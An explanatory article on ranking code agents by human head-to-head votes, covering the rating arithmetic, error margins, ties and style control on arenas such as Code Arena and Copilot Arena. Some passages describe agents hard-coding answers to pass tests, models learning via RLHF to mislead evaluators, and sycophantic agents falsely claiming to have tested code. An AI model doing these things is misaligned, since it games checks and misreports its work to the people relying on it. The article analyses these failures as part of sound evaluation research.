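# Head-to-head human votes as a measure of code agents

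## How votes between two programs become a ranking

Head-to-head voting measures AI systems by asking people to compare their work. A person types a request, two systems respond, and the person picks the better response without knowing which system produced it. Public websites called arenas collect hundreds of thousands of these votes and use them to rank models. The method began with chatbots and now extends to code agents, which are AI systems that write, run and edit software over many steps, using tools such as a terminal and a file system. People disagree about whether a high rank shows that an agent's software works, resists attack and would be easy for another developer to take over, or mainly that it looked good to the voters.

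Suppose someone asks a code agent to build a text editor with a dark mode. The agent's language model works in steps rather than replying with one block of text. It issues commands to create, edit or run files, reads the results, and tries again where something broke. This produces a folder of files and, if all goes well, an application that starts. Arena, the company behind the largest of these voting sites, logs every action the agent takes on Code Arena, its platform for web applications.

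The older way to score code agents is with execution-based checks, which run the program, such as unit tests, builds or scripted clicks through the application. The score is the number of tasks on which the agent's output passes. HumanEval, an early benchmark, does this for single functions, and SWE-bench does it for reported problems in open-source projects. The score is absolute, say 70 tasks out of 100, and anyone with the same tests and output can reproduce it, but it covers only what the test writers thought to check.

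*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) described a voting procedure that needs no tests and that later code arenas adapted. A visitor writes any request, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, without names. The visitor can continue the conversation until a winner emerges, then votes for one side or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. It opened in April 2023, and by January 2024 some 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes. Chiang and colleagues chose pairs over marks out of ten because they saw no easy way to hold so many strangers to one grading standard, whereas voters can pick the better of two answers by their own standards.

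When two models write code, one may finish well before the other, and voters might reward its speed by accident. To prevent this, *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a voting site for programs, held back both results until both models had finished and both programs had run.

### What the voter looks at

"Voting on code" covers at least three different experiences. In *Copilot Arena* (2025), an extension for the code editor VS Code, two models each propose a completion where the programmer is typing, and the programmer votes by accepting one with a keyboard shortcut. The programmer makes this choice during real work, but is judging a small piece of code and has usually not yet run it.

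On Code Arena and its predecessor, WebDev Arena, voters can click through two running web applications. BigCodeArena also runs the programs, in ten languages, and lets voters edit and rerun the code. Zhuo and colleagues argue that voters need to see programs run because people often misjudge whether code is correct when they only read it. In their example, two models were asked for a photo gallery and both wrote source code that looked reasonable, but one gallery was clearly better when the code was run.

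Voters can also examine a record of what an agent did. SWE-Agent-Arena sends the same task to two anonymous command-line agents, each in its own copy of an isolated folder, and shows the voter the changes each agent made to the files. The voter can send follow-up requests before choosing.

Voters see different things in these set-ups. Someone who only clicks through an application doesn't see how its code is organised, and someone who reads a list of file changes may never see the page they produce. A finding about votes on snippets therefore may not hold for votes on applications.

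### Four qualities that a vote might reflect

Take a request for a small web page on which friends can split a restaurant bill.

Software is *correct* if it does what the request requires, including in cases the user did not try. For example, a page that divides 10 euros among three people and assigns each a share of 3.33 leaves a cent unpaid, but a voter who tests it with 30 euros will not see the error.

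*Security* is whether the software resists deliberate misuse. If the page inserts the name a friend types directly into its own code, a malicious friend can type a short script instead, and that script will run in everyone else's browser.

*Maintainability* is how easily other developers can understand, change and extend the code. Suppose the restaurant adds a 12.5% service charge, and the agent has typed that number in nine places instead of defining it once. The page works correctly now, but a developer who has to change the charge next year will probably miss one of the nine places.

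*Polish* is the visible part, meaning the layout, formatting, comments and a confident explanation of what the program does. A page with soft shadows and an animated total has polish whether or not the cent is missing.

Of the four, only polish is visible to every voter without effort. To judge the others, a voter must try a well-chosen input, try a hostile one, or read the source code. BigCodeArena invites voters to comment separately on correctness, efficiency, maintainability and interface design, but these comments are optional, and its main ranking is based on voters' overall choices.

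### From votes to ratings

A pile of votes is not yet a ranking. Some models have met often and others never, and a win over a strong opponent should count for more than a win over a weak one. Nearly all arenas solve this with the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. It gives each competitor a single number for strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

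P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

A computer searches for the strengths that would make the actual votes most probable. Because it estimates all the strengths at once, votes between programs A and B and between B and C also help show how A compares with C, even if no one has voted between those two.

Arenas usually publish the strengths on a scale borrowed from chess. The site's original operator, a research group, launched it with chess-style Elo ratings, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explained, and these shift a little after every game. In December 2023 LMSYS moved to Bradley–Terry. A chess player improves or declines, so recent games deserve more weight, whereas a released model is supposed to stay the same. The familiar scale survived the change. On it, with ratings R_A and R_B,

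P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a win rate of 91%. The two formulas express the same model in different units, with one unit of strength equal to about 174 points.

The Code Arena table that Arena (2026) published on 12 February 2026 gives real numbers to work with. It drew on 151,146 votes for 41 models, and these are five of its rows:

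| Place | Developer | Rating | Votes | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | 1567 ± 17 | 1,625 | 1–2 |
| 2 | Anthropic | 1560 ± 15 | 2,113 | 1–2 |
| 3 | Anthropic | 1503 ± 8 | 9,892 | 3 |
| 4 | OpenAI | 1473 ± 16 | 1,691 | 4–7 |
| 41 | Mistral | 1101 ± 22 | 1,021 | 40–41 |

The leader is 64 points ahead of the model in third place, so its predicted win rate against that model is 1 / (1 + 10^(−64/400)), or about 59%, counting each tie as half a win. Its predicted win rate is 51% against the model in second place, which is 7 points behind, and 94% against the model in last place.

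Some sites publish similar-looking ratings on a different scale. BigCodeArena's published rating code multiplies strengths from the first formula directly by 400, so a gap of 64 points there predicts a win rate of 54%.

A single rating per model also hides differences between kinds of request. When Arena broke down the WebDev Arena votes by topic, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash was among the weakest models at building games but did much better on other topics. Its overall rating was an average over the mix of games, dashboards and landing pages that people requested.

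### What the error margins cover

The figures after the ± sign mark a 95% confidence interval. The interval reflects only how much the rating might have differed by chance with another batch of votes from the same sort of people making the same sort of requests. BigCodeArena estimates it with the bootstrap, drawing a new sample at random from the votes it collected, allowing repeats, and recomputing every rating. It does this 100 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. Arena, then called LMArena, replaced the bootstrap with a direct formula in the ranking software it released in December 2025.

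More votes make the interval narrower, but halving it takes about four times as many. The table roughly fits this pattern, with ± 15 for the model with 2,113 votes and ± 8 for the one with 9,892. Arena's policy, set out in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, is to list a model only once it has at least 1,000 votes.

The intervals also determine the "possible ranks" in the last column. Arena defines a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of its own. The top two intervals overlap, so either model could rank first. The third model's interval ends at 1511, below the second model's, which starts at 1545, so its place is secure by this definition.

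None of this corrects an error that all voters share. In the bill-splitting example, 59% of voters might prefer the version that loses a cent, because it looks nicer and nobody enters an amount that doesn't divide evenly. With 1,000 votes, the margin of error on that 59% is about three percentage points, and with 100,000 it is about 0.3. The extra votes give a more precise measure of how often people choose the faulty page, but they don't reveal the fault. A narrow interval is evidence that voters' preferences are stable, but checking whether those preferences follow correctness requires some other source of information about the programs.

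The interval also does not account for the choice of requests. On WebDev Arena, a large share of votes came from people who had clicked a sample request on the front page. When Arena removed the duplicates, the number of votes fell from 103,096 to 61,473, but the order of the models barely changed. This suggests that the duplicates did little to distort the ranking, though both versions depend on the same pool of users.

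A few votes can decide which model ranks first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes one would have to delete to change the top model. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, deleted the most influential votes, and recomputed the ratings in full to confirm that the order had changed. On a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, deleting two was enough. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below fortieth, and without those losses it took first place from another version of GPT-4. On WebDev Arena, deleting 18 of 10,501 votes was enough to change the top model.

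This is a worst case, because votes lost by chance would not be the most damaging ones. The two leaders on Chatbot Arena were also close relatives with nearly equal ratings, so swapping them would not have misled anyone badly. Professional basketball rankings are nearly as fragile. By the same method, removing 17 of 109,892 games changes which team comes first. The result undermines the habit of treating "number one" as a fact about a model. Arena's intervals are only a partial safeguard, because Huang and colleagues also found models that ranked alone at the top by the interval method but lost that status after a few votes were deleted.

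The ranking on MT-bench, which has 80 carefully designed questions and expert voters, held up much better than the others. It took 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) to change the leader. Huang and colleagues credit the experts and the questions. The experts are probably not the whole explanation, since the ranking was also fairly stable when a language model did the judging (40 of 2,400 votes, or 1.7%). MT-bench compared only six models, so the gap between first and second may have been wider.

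### Ties, and pairs in which both programs fail

The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every rating in the table would not change any predicted win rate. An arena therefore has to choose a reference point for its scale, and Chatbot Arena set one older open model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. Because ratings are relative, a rating of 1,567 doesn't measure how often a model's programs work. If all 41 models started producing twice as many bugs and voters still chose between them in the same proportions, the ratings would stay the same.

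The "both bad" button is the only one that lets voters judge the programs themselves and not just their order, so it could in principle add the information about quality that the ranking lacks. But BigCodeArena's code treats "both bad" the same as "tie" and credits each model with half a win, so the ranking doesn't distinguish a draw between two excellent programs from a draw between two that crash on opening.

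In Arena's analysis of WebDev Arena, 26% of votes were ties, compared with 35% on Chatbot Arena. On WebDev Arena, 18% of all votes were "both bad", which is more than two thirds of the ties if the 26% includes them, as the analysis implies. Voters often chose "both bad" because the model had called a software library that did not exist or written code that would not compile.

The same votes can produce very different leads depending on how ties are counted. Suppose models A and B are compared 100 times, and A wins 30, B wins 10 and 60 are ties. If each tie counts as half a win, A scores 60%, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. That lead is the same whether the ties were between good programs or broken ones. If ties are discarded, A has won 30 of 40 comparisons, or 75%, which corresponds to a lead of about 191 points.

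Counting a draw as half a win makes sense if a draw means that two models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) questions that assumption. The study used three sets of arena votes, on text, search and images, in which 30–40% of the votes were draws. It went through each set in chronological order, predicting every result from the ratings so far. Predictions improved by roughly 1–3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system, when draws did not change the ratings, even though the results to predict still included draws. Leaving out the same number of votes at random brought no such gain, so the improvement did not come merely from using less data.

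Tang and colleagues also looked at when draws happen. They had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 requests from the text arena for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest requests and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings made almost no difference. This suggests that draws depend more on the request than on the models, because both models will get an easy request right when it has one correct answer.

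The improvement in prediction is small, and none of the three datasets is specific to code. I expect draws to be harder to interpret for code, because the many "both bad" votes on WebDev Arena suggest that draws also occur when neither model managed the task. A draw between two code agents can come from a request that was too easy or too hard, and a rating that pools both kinds of draw does not distinguish between them.

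People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about what the ratings measure. Some think voters notice failures and annoyances that test authors didn't anticipate, so votes are a better guide to useful software than a test pass rate. Others think voters reward what they can see, so polished programs rank higher whether or not their code is sound. Still others think a code agent should be judged over a whole session of real work, rather than by comparing two finished outputs.

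## The case for votes: people judge what tests leave out

A test suite checks only what its writers specified. For the page that splits a restaurant bill, they might check that three people's shares of 10 euros add up to 10. They are less likely to check whether a user can find the button that adds a fourth friend, or whether the person who asked for the page wanted equal shares. People who favour votes argue that users care a great deal about such things, and that someone using the program will notice a problem without having predicted it.

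LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*, which launched Code Arena in November 2025, agreed that correctness matters but argued that evaluation also has to follow the cycle of planning, testing and refining in which people build software. One user, for example, whose request Arena later published, wanted an app that plots a function with its first and second derivatives, and asked the model to "make it simple and easy to use". A test can confirm that the app plots the derivative of x² as 2x, but ease of use is much harder to test. Professional programmers also have unwritten standards, and a project's maintainers may reject a patch that passes every test.

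Tests are also all or nothing. A function that mishandles one rare input fails just like one that doesn't run at all, even though a programmer could fix the first by changing a line. *Copilot Arena* argues that votes capture this difference, because people can prefer an answer that is slightly wrong but still useful.

Fixed test sets also leak. Once the problems and solutions are on the public web, developers may train new models on them, deliberately or not, and those models can then score well from memory. Visitors to an arena type new requests, which have no answer key. This protection is weaker when many visitors click the same sample requests, as they did on WebDev Arena, because developers can train models on those too.

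Finally, an agent that can read the tests may cheat by writing a function that returns the expected answers for the tested inputs and fails on any others. Training can encourage this, since developers often reward models for passing automatic tests. A high pass rate may therefore reflect skill at programming or at getting around the tests.

An agent that has hard-coded the answer for splitting 10 euros among three people cannot predict that a voter will enter 47 euros and five people. Human judgement helps here only if the voter tries inputs like these.

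### Votes from programmers at work

Advocates of votes most readily cite *Copilot Arena*, because its voters were writing their own code and had a reason to want the better suggestion. When a programmer pauses for half a second, the autocomplete extension sends the surrounding code to two models and displays both completions, one above the other, in random order. Tab accepts the top one and Shift+Tab the bottom one. A programmer who likes neither can keep typing without voting.

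Speed was a problem for this design. The extension holds back both completions until both are ready, as BigCodeArena does, so the programmer always waits for the slower model. The longer the wait, the less often people accepted anything. The team therefore estimated how long each pair of models would take, using a log-normal distribution, which allows for occasional very long delays. It then drew pairs at random with these probabilities:

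P(pair i, j) = e^(θ_ij / τ) / (sum of e^(θ_kl / τ) over all pairs k, l)

The computer adjusts the scores θ to reduce the expected wait, so faster pairs get higher scores. The number τ controls how strongly the scores count, from showing almost only the fastest pairs when τ is low to showing all pairs equally often when it is very high. With τ between 5 and 10, the median wait was 1.07 seconds, down from 1.61 when all pairs were chosen equally often. Slow pairs still appeared often enough to be ranked.

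Programmers often want code for a gap in the middle of a file, but chat models are trained to write from beginning to end. In early trials they repeated existing code or broke the formatting, and the results were close to unusable. The team then had each model write a longer snippet that overlapped with the code on both sides of the gap, and removed the overlap automatically. On a benchmark of 1,640 gaps, this raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate from 56.1% to 73.0%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 7.4% to 49%. The votes therefore reflect how most of these models perform with this method, since few would have been competitive without it.

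Over three months, the extension served more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models to 1,642 users, who cast 11,604 votes, or about one for every 390 suggestions. DeepSeek Coder and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, with Mistral's code model, Codestral, close behind. Five models of similar strength ranked in the middle, and Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4o mini came last.

The team compared this order with five other rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.62 with Chatbot Arena's ranking for coding requests and 0.48 with its general ranking. For the three test-based benchmarks, LiveBench, LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, it was between −0.15 and 0.10. Knowing which models passed more tests barely helped predict which ones these programmers preferred.

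The team's two explanations were that human feedback captures qualities that tests miss, and that the programmers' work differed from the benchmark tasks. The programmers' files covered 103 programming languages, whereas each of the three benchmarks uses one. Only 18% of the work was algorithm design, the kind of problem found in coding competitions. The rest included web pages, server code, games and machine learning. The files were also longer, with a 95th percentile of more than 18,000 characters, compared with 3,900 or less in the three benchmarks.

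To see how much such differences matter, the team split the votes in half in four different ways. For each split, they counted how many of the 45 pairs of models had a win rate that differed substantially (by more than 16.6 percentage points) between the two halves.

| Split | Pairs with a substantial change |
|---|---|
| Web page and server code vs algorithm design | 14 of 45 |
| Longest vs shortest files | 8 of 45 |
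| Filling a gap vs continuing at the end | 7 of 45 |
| Other languages vs Python | 3 of 45 |

The type of task mattered most, and a model that did well in Python usually did well in other languages. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model in the study, did worse relative to four rivals on web page and server code. Smaller models tended to do relatively better on work that resembled benchmark problems. The team suspects that these smaller models were trained on too many competition-style exercises.

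### Votes on running applications

Arena launched WebDev Arena in December 2024 to collect votes on whole programs. Visitors typed requests such as "Build a simple chess game" and tried the applications that two models built before voting. Website design was the largest category, at 15.3% of requests, followed by games at 12.1% and copies of existing sites at 11.6%.

The models did not yet work as agents, and each wrote a single file. The instructions required the React library, the TypeScript language and the Tailwind styling system. Arena also had many models answer in a fixed format with separate fields for the code, the explanation and the libraries needed. When it tried the same models without this format, their ratings rose by 13 to 89 points. Such a large effect from a change in format suggests that votes can reflect differences in output that a developer would care about, but also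 that a rating applies to a model together with the software around it.

On Code Arena, which replaced WebDev Arena, models work as agents, planning the application and then building and revising it in steps. The application appears in the browser while the model is still building it. The visitor can click through the live result, open the source files and ask for further changes. The visitor then votes, and the platform stores the vote along with the model version and how long the model took. LMArena started a new ranking for Code Arena and did not carry over any WebDev Arena votes, because the two systems collected votes under different conditions.

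LMArena named three criteria for these votes: functionality (whether the application does what it is supposed to do), usability (whether it is clear, responsive and intuitive) and fidelity (whether it matches the design or behaviour the user requested). The company added design, taste and aesthetics in its description of the voting step. A voter can apply all of these without opening a source file, and none of them covers whether the code is secure or easy to change. The public table gives each model one rating, so a reader can't tell how much each criterion contributed.

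The number of votes has grown quickly. LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) listed 95,449 votes for 34 models on 9 January. By 19 June, Arena had 391,241 votes for 90 models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena opened a separate ranking on 28 July for full-stack applications, which include the server side as well as the page in the browser, and kept adding models through the autumn. In November Arena (2026) added a ranking for 3D work.

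These votes cover much more than the web pages the site began with. When Arena sorted more than 250,000 requests from a five-month period, the most common type, at about 29%, asked for something modelled on a known product or interface. One user wanted a Windows 95 desktop with draggable windows and a working start menu. Anyone who remembers Windows 95 can judge the result in a minute, whereas a test author would have to write down what makes it look right. The case for votes is probably strongest for requests like this, because the user already has a picture of the result in mind.

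The same analysis found that models' ranks varied by type of request. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was especially strong on games and simulations, and Meta's Muse Spark on marketing sites and consumer products. Requests were also shifting from games and simulations toward business sites, dashboards and consumer apps. A model's overall rank can therefore change with the mix of requests, even if the model and the voters' tastes stay the same.

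### Instructions that unit tests ignore

A vote records which program someone preferred but not why. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure one likely reason in *SWE-IF*, first released as "Vibe Checker". They proposed that programmers also judge whether a model follows non-functional instructions, which concern how the code is written rather than what it must do.

To measure this without human judges, they needed instructions that a computer can check. They began with more than 800 rules from Ruff, a program that inspects Python code for poor style and common mistakes, and added some instructions about documentation outside the code. They removed rules that overlapped or applied only in unusual cases. They also removed any that Gemini 2.5 Flash already followed more than 90% of the time with no loss of correctness. This left 30 instructions:

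| Category | Instructions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding style | 9 | No line longer than 79 characters |
| Logic and code patterns | 9 | At most two branches in each function |
| Documentation | 6 | Explanations in Google's standard format |
| Error handling | 4 | The current name for a type of system error, not its older aliases |
| Libraries | 2 | A newer library for handling file paths |

Zhong and colleagues added five instructions to each of the 1,140 problems in BigCodeBench, which resemble everyday programming, and the 1,055 in LiveCodeBench, which come from competitions. Each instruction comes with a small program that returns pass or fail. The researchers kept the original unit tests, so they could score correctness and instruction following separately. They then tested 31 models from ten families, giving all the instructions at once in some runs and one at a time in others.

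Claude 4 Opus did best when given all five instructions at once on the everyday problems, but it followed all five in only 46.75% of cases. The instructions also made the code less correct, although none of them changed what it was supposed to do. On the same problems, the average pass rate fell by 5.8% of its original level when the models received five instructions together, and by 9.3% when they received them one by one. A programmer who insists on a house style may therefore get more bugs, and a test suite without such instructions would not show this.

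Zhong and colleagues then compared both scores with human preferences, using the ratings in LMArena's text-based coding category on 18 September 2025, which drew on more than 800,000 votes. The voters had compared chat answers, mostly snippets or single files. They did not judge running applications, as voters do in Code Arena, or accept completions in an editor, so the result is only indirect evidence about code agents.

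The two scores were combined with a weight α between 0 and 1:

combined score = α × instruction following + (1 − α) × correctness

Here, correctness is the share of original problems for which a model's code passed the tests, and instruction following is the share of cases in which it obeyed a single added instruction. Zhong and colleagues varied α to find the combined score that correlated best with the voters' ratings. On the everyday problems, the best α was 0.4 for Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the numbers follow a straight line, and 0.7 for rank correlation. On both benchmarks, the best mixture beat either score alone by what they call a clear margin.

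Instruction following alone predicted the ratings better than correctness alone on the everyday problems, with a rank correlation more than 0.1 higher, but correctness was the better predictor on the competition problems. This difference fits the idea that people care more about how code is written when they expect to keep using it.

But the search over α includes 0 and 1, so the best mixture can't do worse than either score alone on the data used to choose it. A fairer test would choose α on some models and use it to predict the ratings of others.

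The correctness score may also have been a weak baseline. On the everyday problems, GPT-5 passed 46.5% and the much older GPT-4o passed 49.8%, yet GPT-5's rating from voters was 115 points higher. If a benchmark barely separates old models from new ones, adding almost any measure on which newer models score higher will improve the prediction of voters' ratings. Newer models did score higher on instruction following. On the competition problems, GPT-5 followed a single instruction 82.2% of the time and GPT-4o 60.9%.

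The voters generally had not asked for lines under 79 characters or Google-style documentation. A model that obeys those rules may simply be good at following instructions, which voters would notice in other ways. The study supports the claim that pass rates on these benchmarks leave out something voters respond to, but it gives much weaker evidence that the missing part is coding style.

### Three reasons why rankings can differ

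When votes rank models differently from tests, the votes may be measuring something the tests miss, as advocates often conclude. The rankings would also differ if voters and tests dealt with different tasks, or if one ranking were mostly noise. The *Copilot Arena* data can only partly separate these explanations.

However many votes the study collected, its correlations compare ten models at most, so each one is very uncertain. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.10 among ten models is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7. For a correlation of 0.62, the range is about 0 to 0.9. These ranges overlap too much for the study to establish that its voters agreed more with Chatbot Arena than with the tests. The three low correlations are not independent evidence, because they all involve the same ranking of the same few models.

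The middle of that ranking is also unstable. The five models there had estimated strengths between −0.04 and −0.07, with intervals of about 0.03 on either side, so another batch of votes could easily have ordered them differently. Reordering half the list can change a rank correlation a lot. The top and bottom groups are more secure.

Votes can also contain errors that more data won't remove. In *Copilot Arena*, users chose the top completion 86% of the time. They took a median of 6 seconds to choose it, compared with 9 seconds for the bottom one, which suggests they weren't just pressing Tab by reflex. Because the order was random, the preference for the top completion didn't favour any model, but it did make the models look more alike. The estimated strengths of the best and worst models, 0.07 and −0.15, imply that the best would win only 55% of comparisons between them.

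Because of this habit, the small gaps in the ranking may understate real differences in quality. Suppose 72% of votes went to the top completion whatever it contained, and users decided the other 28% on merit. The top completion would then win 86% of the time, as it did. For the best model to win 55% overall, it would have to win about 70% of the votes decided on merit. Nobody knows whether the votes actually split this way.

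The evidence that the tasks mattered is stronger. The 45 pairs of models shared 11,604 votes, or about 258 per pair, of which roughly 46 would have concerned algorithm design. With samples that small, a change of 17 percentage points would occur by chance in perhaps one pair in ten, or four or five pairs in total. The team found 14 such changes when it compared web page and server code with algorithm design, which is hard to attribute to chance. It found only eight for file length, so the evidence for that effect is weaker.

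The team's own gap-filling test, which covers nine of the ten ranked models, is closer to what its users were doing than the three public benchmarks are. With overlaps removed automatically, the models' scores on this test have a rank correlation of about 0.4 with their order in the votes. With nine models this is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if tests and votes agree better when the tasks are similar.

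Leaked test answers probably explain less of the disagreement. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench regularly add new problems to make memorising harder, but their rankings were still about as far from the programmers' preferences as BigCodeBench's. Models could still have been trained too heavily on that general style of problem, as the team suspects the smaller models were.

The main evidence that votes are the better measure is their agreement with Chatbot Arena's coding ranking, because the tasks there were quite different. Only 2.6% of Chatbot Arena's coding requests involved filling a gap, and only 40% included any code. If the agreement is real, voters may have recognised a quality that the tests missed, or they may have shared a taste that has little to do with quality. The team found that users favoured longer completions, but adjusting the ratings for length and speed left the three groups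 of models essentially unchanged. Other shared tastes could still explain the agreement.

Settling the matter would require knowing how the accepted code turned out. The study did not run tests on the two completions that a programmer saw, so we don't know how often the preferred one was correct. It also did not report how much of the accepted code programmers later deleted or rewrote. The team lists the survival of accepted code as a measure for future work. This would be valuable because a programmer who accepts a faulty line after seven seconds may find the fault an hour later.

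## The case against votes: people reward what they can see

In seven seconds, a voter can see whether a suggestion looks right but can seldom check whether it is correct. Critics of votes argue that hurried voters therefore favour polish, which they can see at once, and overlook defects that take work to find. Developers then train or select models to win these votes, and the models get better at producing code that looks right without necessarily getting better at programming.

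### Why a hidden defect loses few votes

To find the missing cent on the bill-splitting page, a voter would have to test both programs with an amount that doesn't divide evenly and add up the shares. Nobody pays arena voters to do this, and many will close the page after voting, so a defect that would annoy real users won't affect them.

Checking code is hard even for people who have time and are paid for accuracy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which ten students with Python experience judged whether programs were correct. The students could run their own tests, had ten minutes for each program, and earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence. They spent an average of nine minutes per program and still accepted about 30% of the wrong ones. The programs solved difficult algorithmic exercises, so their errors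 were probably harder to find than a button that doesn't work on a web page. But an arena voter has two programs to check and may spend only a minute on them.

A simple calculation shows how many voters would have to find the missing cent before it decided the result:

share of votes for the correct page = d + (1 − d) × (1 − s)

If 10% of voters find the defect and all of them vote for the correct page, while 70% of the others prefer the faulty page for its looks, the correct page gets only 37% of the votes. With the same 70% preference among the others, the pages tie when about 29% of voters find the defect.

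These numbers are invented, but the formula also shows where the critics' argument stops applying. If a program crashes on opening, d is close to 100%, and votes follow correctness whatever people think of the colours. On WebDev Arena, voters pressed "both bad" when code would not compile. The argument therefore concerns defects that voters can miss in a short visit, and its strength depends on how often they miss them. Studies of developers' accuracy have tried to measure this.

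An early experiment with written answers fits the argument. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji produced answers with deliberate flaws and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Factual errors are harder to notice than shortness or clumsy writing because a reader has to know the facts or look them up.

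### Adjusting the ratings for style

In 2024, users of Chatbot Arena wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high, and why Claude ranked lower than their own experience suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) responded with style control, which adds measures of length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

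As before, a and b are the strengths of the two models. Each z measures how much their answers differ in one of four features: length and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. Each γ is the weight for one feature, and the computer estimates the weights and strengths together from the votes. If longer answers tend to win whichever model wrote them, the weight for length will be positive, and a model's rating will exclude the advantage that the formula attributes to length.

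LMSYS measured each difference relative to the total:

z = (A's count − B's count) / (A's count + B's count)

An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) is only slightly longer than one of 500, so z is 0.02. For answers of 40 and 20 tokens, the difference is still 20 tokens, but z is 0.33. LMSYS then put the four features on a common scale so that it could compare their weights.

Length mattered by far the most, with a weight of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit on the common scale is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer longer than its rival by that amount gains about 43 rating points, which raises its chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 56%. When LMSYS left length out of the formula, the weight for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

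The adjustment changed the ranking most for small models with long, heavily formatted answers:

| Model | Rank, all requests | Rank, hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Arena has kept and extended the method. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone to the list of features. Arena still publishes style-controlled ratings for text. In 2026, andreferretti, a user of its public dataset, reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that a new Gemini model was missing, and Arena's staff updated the file.

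In May 2026 Arena used the same technique against two biases unrelated to style. It had begun turning some ordinary chats with a single model into comparisons partway through. In these comparisons, voters favoured the answer on the left and also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the formula for its text, vision, search and document rankings.

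Arena's announcement did not include Code Arena, perhaps only because Code Arena does not collect votes in this way. A bigger obstacle to using style control there is that the features from 2024 describe written answers. A web application's polish lies in its colours, spacing and animation, which counting bold phrases in the accompanying message would not capture. The original style control could adjust votes on chat answers about code, but most of a running application's visual appeal would still affect the rating. Arena uses the same method for the categories within Code Arena as for its main web ranking, so a bias in one would carry over to the others.

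### When polish is a merit

Style control can also remove too much. Because the formula gives each model its own strength, the weight for length comes mainly from cases in which a model wrote more than it usually does against a given opponent. If it wrote more because it worked through the problem step by step, the answer may have been both longer and better. The formula will then attribute some of the improvement to length, and models that always work carefully will lose points.

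LMSYS acknowledged this problem and gave step-by-step reasoning as an example. It planned randomised trials, which could separate the effects of style and quality by varying an answer's length or formatting. Arena gave the same warning about emotional tone, since cheerful answers may also tend to be better. The adjusted rating may therefore penalise useful thoroughness, and it still includes the effect of any polish that nobody has measured.

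Mere decoration is especially hard to identify in code. A simple count of comments doesn't distinguish those that help the next developer by explaining an odd line from those that only repeat the line in English. Appearance can also be part of the task, as when a user asks for an attractive page for a bakery. A voter who chooses the better-looking page is then judging what the user requested, and a formula that removed the effect of good design would make the rating worse.

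In *Evaluating and Aligning CodeLLMs on Human Preference*, Yang and colleagues (2024) treated explanation as part of a good answer. They built CodeArena, a benchmark unrelated to Arena's Code Arena. The paper's opening figure contrasts a fully explained answer with a bare snippet to show what people want beyond code that runs. If both pieces of code work, most people would be better off with the explanation. But a model can write an equally fluent explanation of wrong code, and a reader convinced by it may check the code less.

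An LLM judge scored the answers in CodeArena, so the results are only indirect evidence of what people prefer. LLM judges may also be easily swayed by presentation. *Style Outweighs Substance* studied benchmarks scored this way and found no correlation between the judges' preferences and more concrete measures of model quality.

### Sycophancy and misplaced trust

Critics also claim that models adapt to voters' habits. Developers can't ask people to rate every output during training, so they often train a reward model on human votes and then train the language model to score well with it. If voters favour confident explanations, the reward model will probably learn to score them highly too. Reward models can also encourage longer code.

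*Sycophancy* here means output fitted to the rater's approval instead of the task. A code agent might falsely claim to have tested the bill-splitting page with every kind of amount. It might also agree with a user's mistaken claim about how to calculate the service charge, or put its effort into the animated total because animations win votes. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive, because training strengthens whatever earned approval.

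People accept tidy code that seems to work, and would do so even if no one had trained the model to please them. This problem is separate from a model learning to exploit people's trust, though both lead raters to approve programs that are wrong. Raters who trust too easily need more time or better tools. If the model has learned to exploit that trust, its developers also have to change what they reward.

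To distinguish sycophancy from errors people would make anyway, the same people can judge a model's programs before and after it is trained for approval. If they accept many wrong programs before the training, the cause is their own trust or the difficulty of checking. An increase in wrong programs accepted after the training suggests sycophancy.

### An experiment with programs trained to pass easy checks

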